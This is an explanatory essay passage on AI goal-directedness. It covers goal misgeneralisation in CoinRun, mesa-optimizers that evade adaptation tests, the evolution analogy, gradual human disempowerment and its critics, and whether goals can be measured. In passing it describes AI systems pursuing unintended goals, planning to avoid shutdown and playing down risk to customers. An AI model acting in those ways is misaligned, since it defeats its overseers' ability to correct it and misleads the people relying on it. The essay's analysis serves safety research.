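A high goal-directedness score can also suggest the wrong lasting goal. Suppose a simplified CoinRun level has one choice, left or right, and the coin is always on the right in training. A program that always goes right scores 0.69 both for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end, so no one could distinguish the two goals from the training record alone. If the coin then appears on the left in half of the runs, the score for reaching the coin falls to 0, while the score for reaching the right-hand end stays at 0.69.

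The opposite error is more serious, because a system that fails a test may seem safe. The planning thermostat fails the adaptation test even though it uses search and a model. A trained program that searched for ways to reach its own objective would also fail if it could not learn when the effects of its actions had changed. It would still be the kind of mesa-optimizer that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

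Including the creation process, as Kenton and colleagues often recommend, does not solve this problem. If CoinRun's designers had put the coin on the left throughout training, the program would have learned to go left, so the program and its training together pass the test with the coin as their utility. But the finished program heads for the right-hand end, so testing the two together hides the difference that matters.

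Kenton and colleagues offer adaptation as a way to tell whether a system influences something deliberately or only incidentally. They do not claim that their test detects all the properties that Richard Ngo listed in 2020, which are self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. They describe that list as agency in a much stronger sense than theirs.

### Evolution as a model of training

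Some alignment arguments apply even when the system that causes the problem is not an agent. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced people who care about music and friendship and who use contraception. If training works in a similar way, a program that developers select for one result may end up with a different goal. This argument relies only on a process that selects for results and a product that has goals, so it doesn't matter that natural selection has no model or plan.

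Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), objected that the comparison between natural selection and AI training matches the wrong things. Selection acts on genes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Most of a person's particular goals come from learning during her own life, and selection never adjusts those directly, whereas training directly adjusts a program's behaviour. Someone who loves ice cream learned to like it by eating it while growing up, so she is not like a program that first encounters ice cream after its training has ended.

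Developers can also watch what a program does and change its rewards within days, while selection needs many generations to respond to a new food. These differences make evolution a poor guide to how far AI systems' goals will stray from what their developers intended, but they don't refute the weaker claim that selecting for a result need not produce something that aims at that result. CoinRun is better evidence for this claim than human history is, because it involves training a program.

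### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, create, pay taxes and fight. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and officials rely on it to write and apply the law. Each change may seem sensible to those who make it, but together the changes could become irreversible.

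A growth calculation illustrates the competitive part of the argument. Suppose that half of an economy's firms let AI systems make all their decisions and grow by 3% a month, while the other half keep people in charge and grow by 2%. After five years, the firms with people in charge make up 36% of the economy, and after twenty years 9%. The shares again follow the replicator equation, and nobody has to want the result. Many systems in such an economy would count as agents under the adaptation test, but possibly none of them would have the goal of disempowering people.

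The most serious objection is that losing control of decisions is different from losing power. Shareholders who never attend a meeting still receive their dividends. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, argues that people would still own the capital when wages disappeared, so most income could go to them. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned, and people with money would still decide which books and films sold. Many people might lose their influence, but the leaders of a few states and companies would have strong reasons to keep theirs, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger.

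On this view, the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. The notes rate scenarios in which every human loses power despite technically aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. They also describe a more plausible version, in which firms gain an advantage from slightly misaligned AI systems and people adopt beliefs that excuse using them. Because customers then choose systems that play down the risk, few people listen to the truthful advisers that exist.

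The notes' objection succeeds against the growth calculation, which doesn't account for who owns the firms. To show that growth would lead to disempowerment, one also has to explain why the owners could no longer enforce their claims, or why AI systems would spend the firms' money on something other than what the owners want. Misalignment would explain both. The objection is less reassuring to people who own little, since they could lose almost all their influence even if it is correct.

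Another criticism, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, include only feedback that makes the risk worse. He argues that they leave out the organised opposition that a society would probably mount as it lost control. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before such AI exists.

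Opposition would probably change the course of events, but it might not restore people's influence. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the workers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers no longer need them. The slow pace gives people time to respond, but their strongest responses may work only in the early stages.

### Measuring goals, or listing properties

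*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, mainly because goals can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food right now, and there is no general method for choosing among these descriptions. The paper concludes that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

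They also object that the usual models assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Looking inside a system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can carry out the same task in many ways.

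That experiment used raw weights. The rough maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered suggest that the activity inside a running model can be easier to interpret. But finding where a system represents the goal square doesn't establish that it wants to get there.

The point about detail applies to two of the five properties, having a persistent goal and having a coherent one. Whether a thermostat keeps its goal beside a hot lamp depends on whether the goal concerns the temperature of its strip or of the room. But an experimenter can often test which of two named goals a system has. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun program did not reliably pursue it. A further experiment would be needed to settle whether the program's goal was to reach the right-hand wall or just to keep moving right.

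The other three properties depend less on how one describes a goal. An engineer can read a planning thermostat's code and see whether it compares starting times, what its model includes and which switch it controls. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. They would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe how those systems behave. This avoids naming a goal in advance, but it provides evidence only about situations that resemble the simulations.

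Other sceptics regard agents as a loose cluster of systems with no sharp boundary. They would rather discuss the properties of a particular system that matter for safety than decide whether thermostats and companies count as agents. The systems above give this view considerable support, because a company and a river can both pass an agency test but only the company can plan to avoid being shut down.

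Whether a system has a given property can also be disputed. Whether natural selection counts as a search is about as unclear as whether it counts as an agent. But it is easier to see what depends on the answer when the question is about a specific property. The argument from human evolution works whether or not natural selection counts as a search, while an argument about hidden plans applies only to systems that can make such plans.

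A list of properties is also easier to apply to systems with several parts. Suppose a language model supplies the plans, a user supplies the goal, and another program has access to the user's bank account. It may be impossible to say which part is the agent, but someone deciding whether to connect the account can still ask what the whole system can predict, how it chooses among plans, and how much money it could move before anybody noticed.
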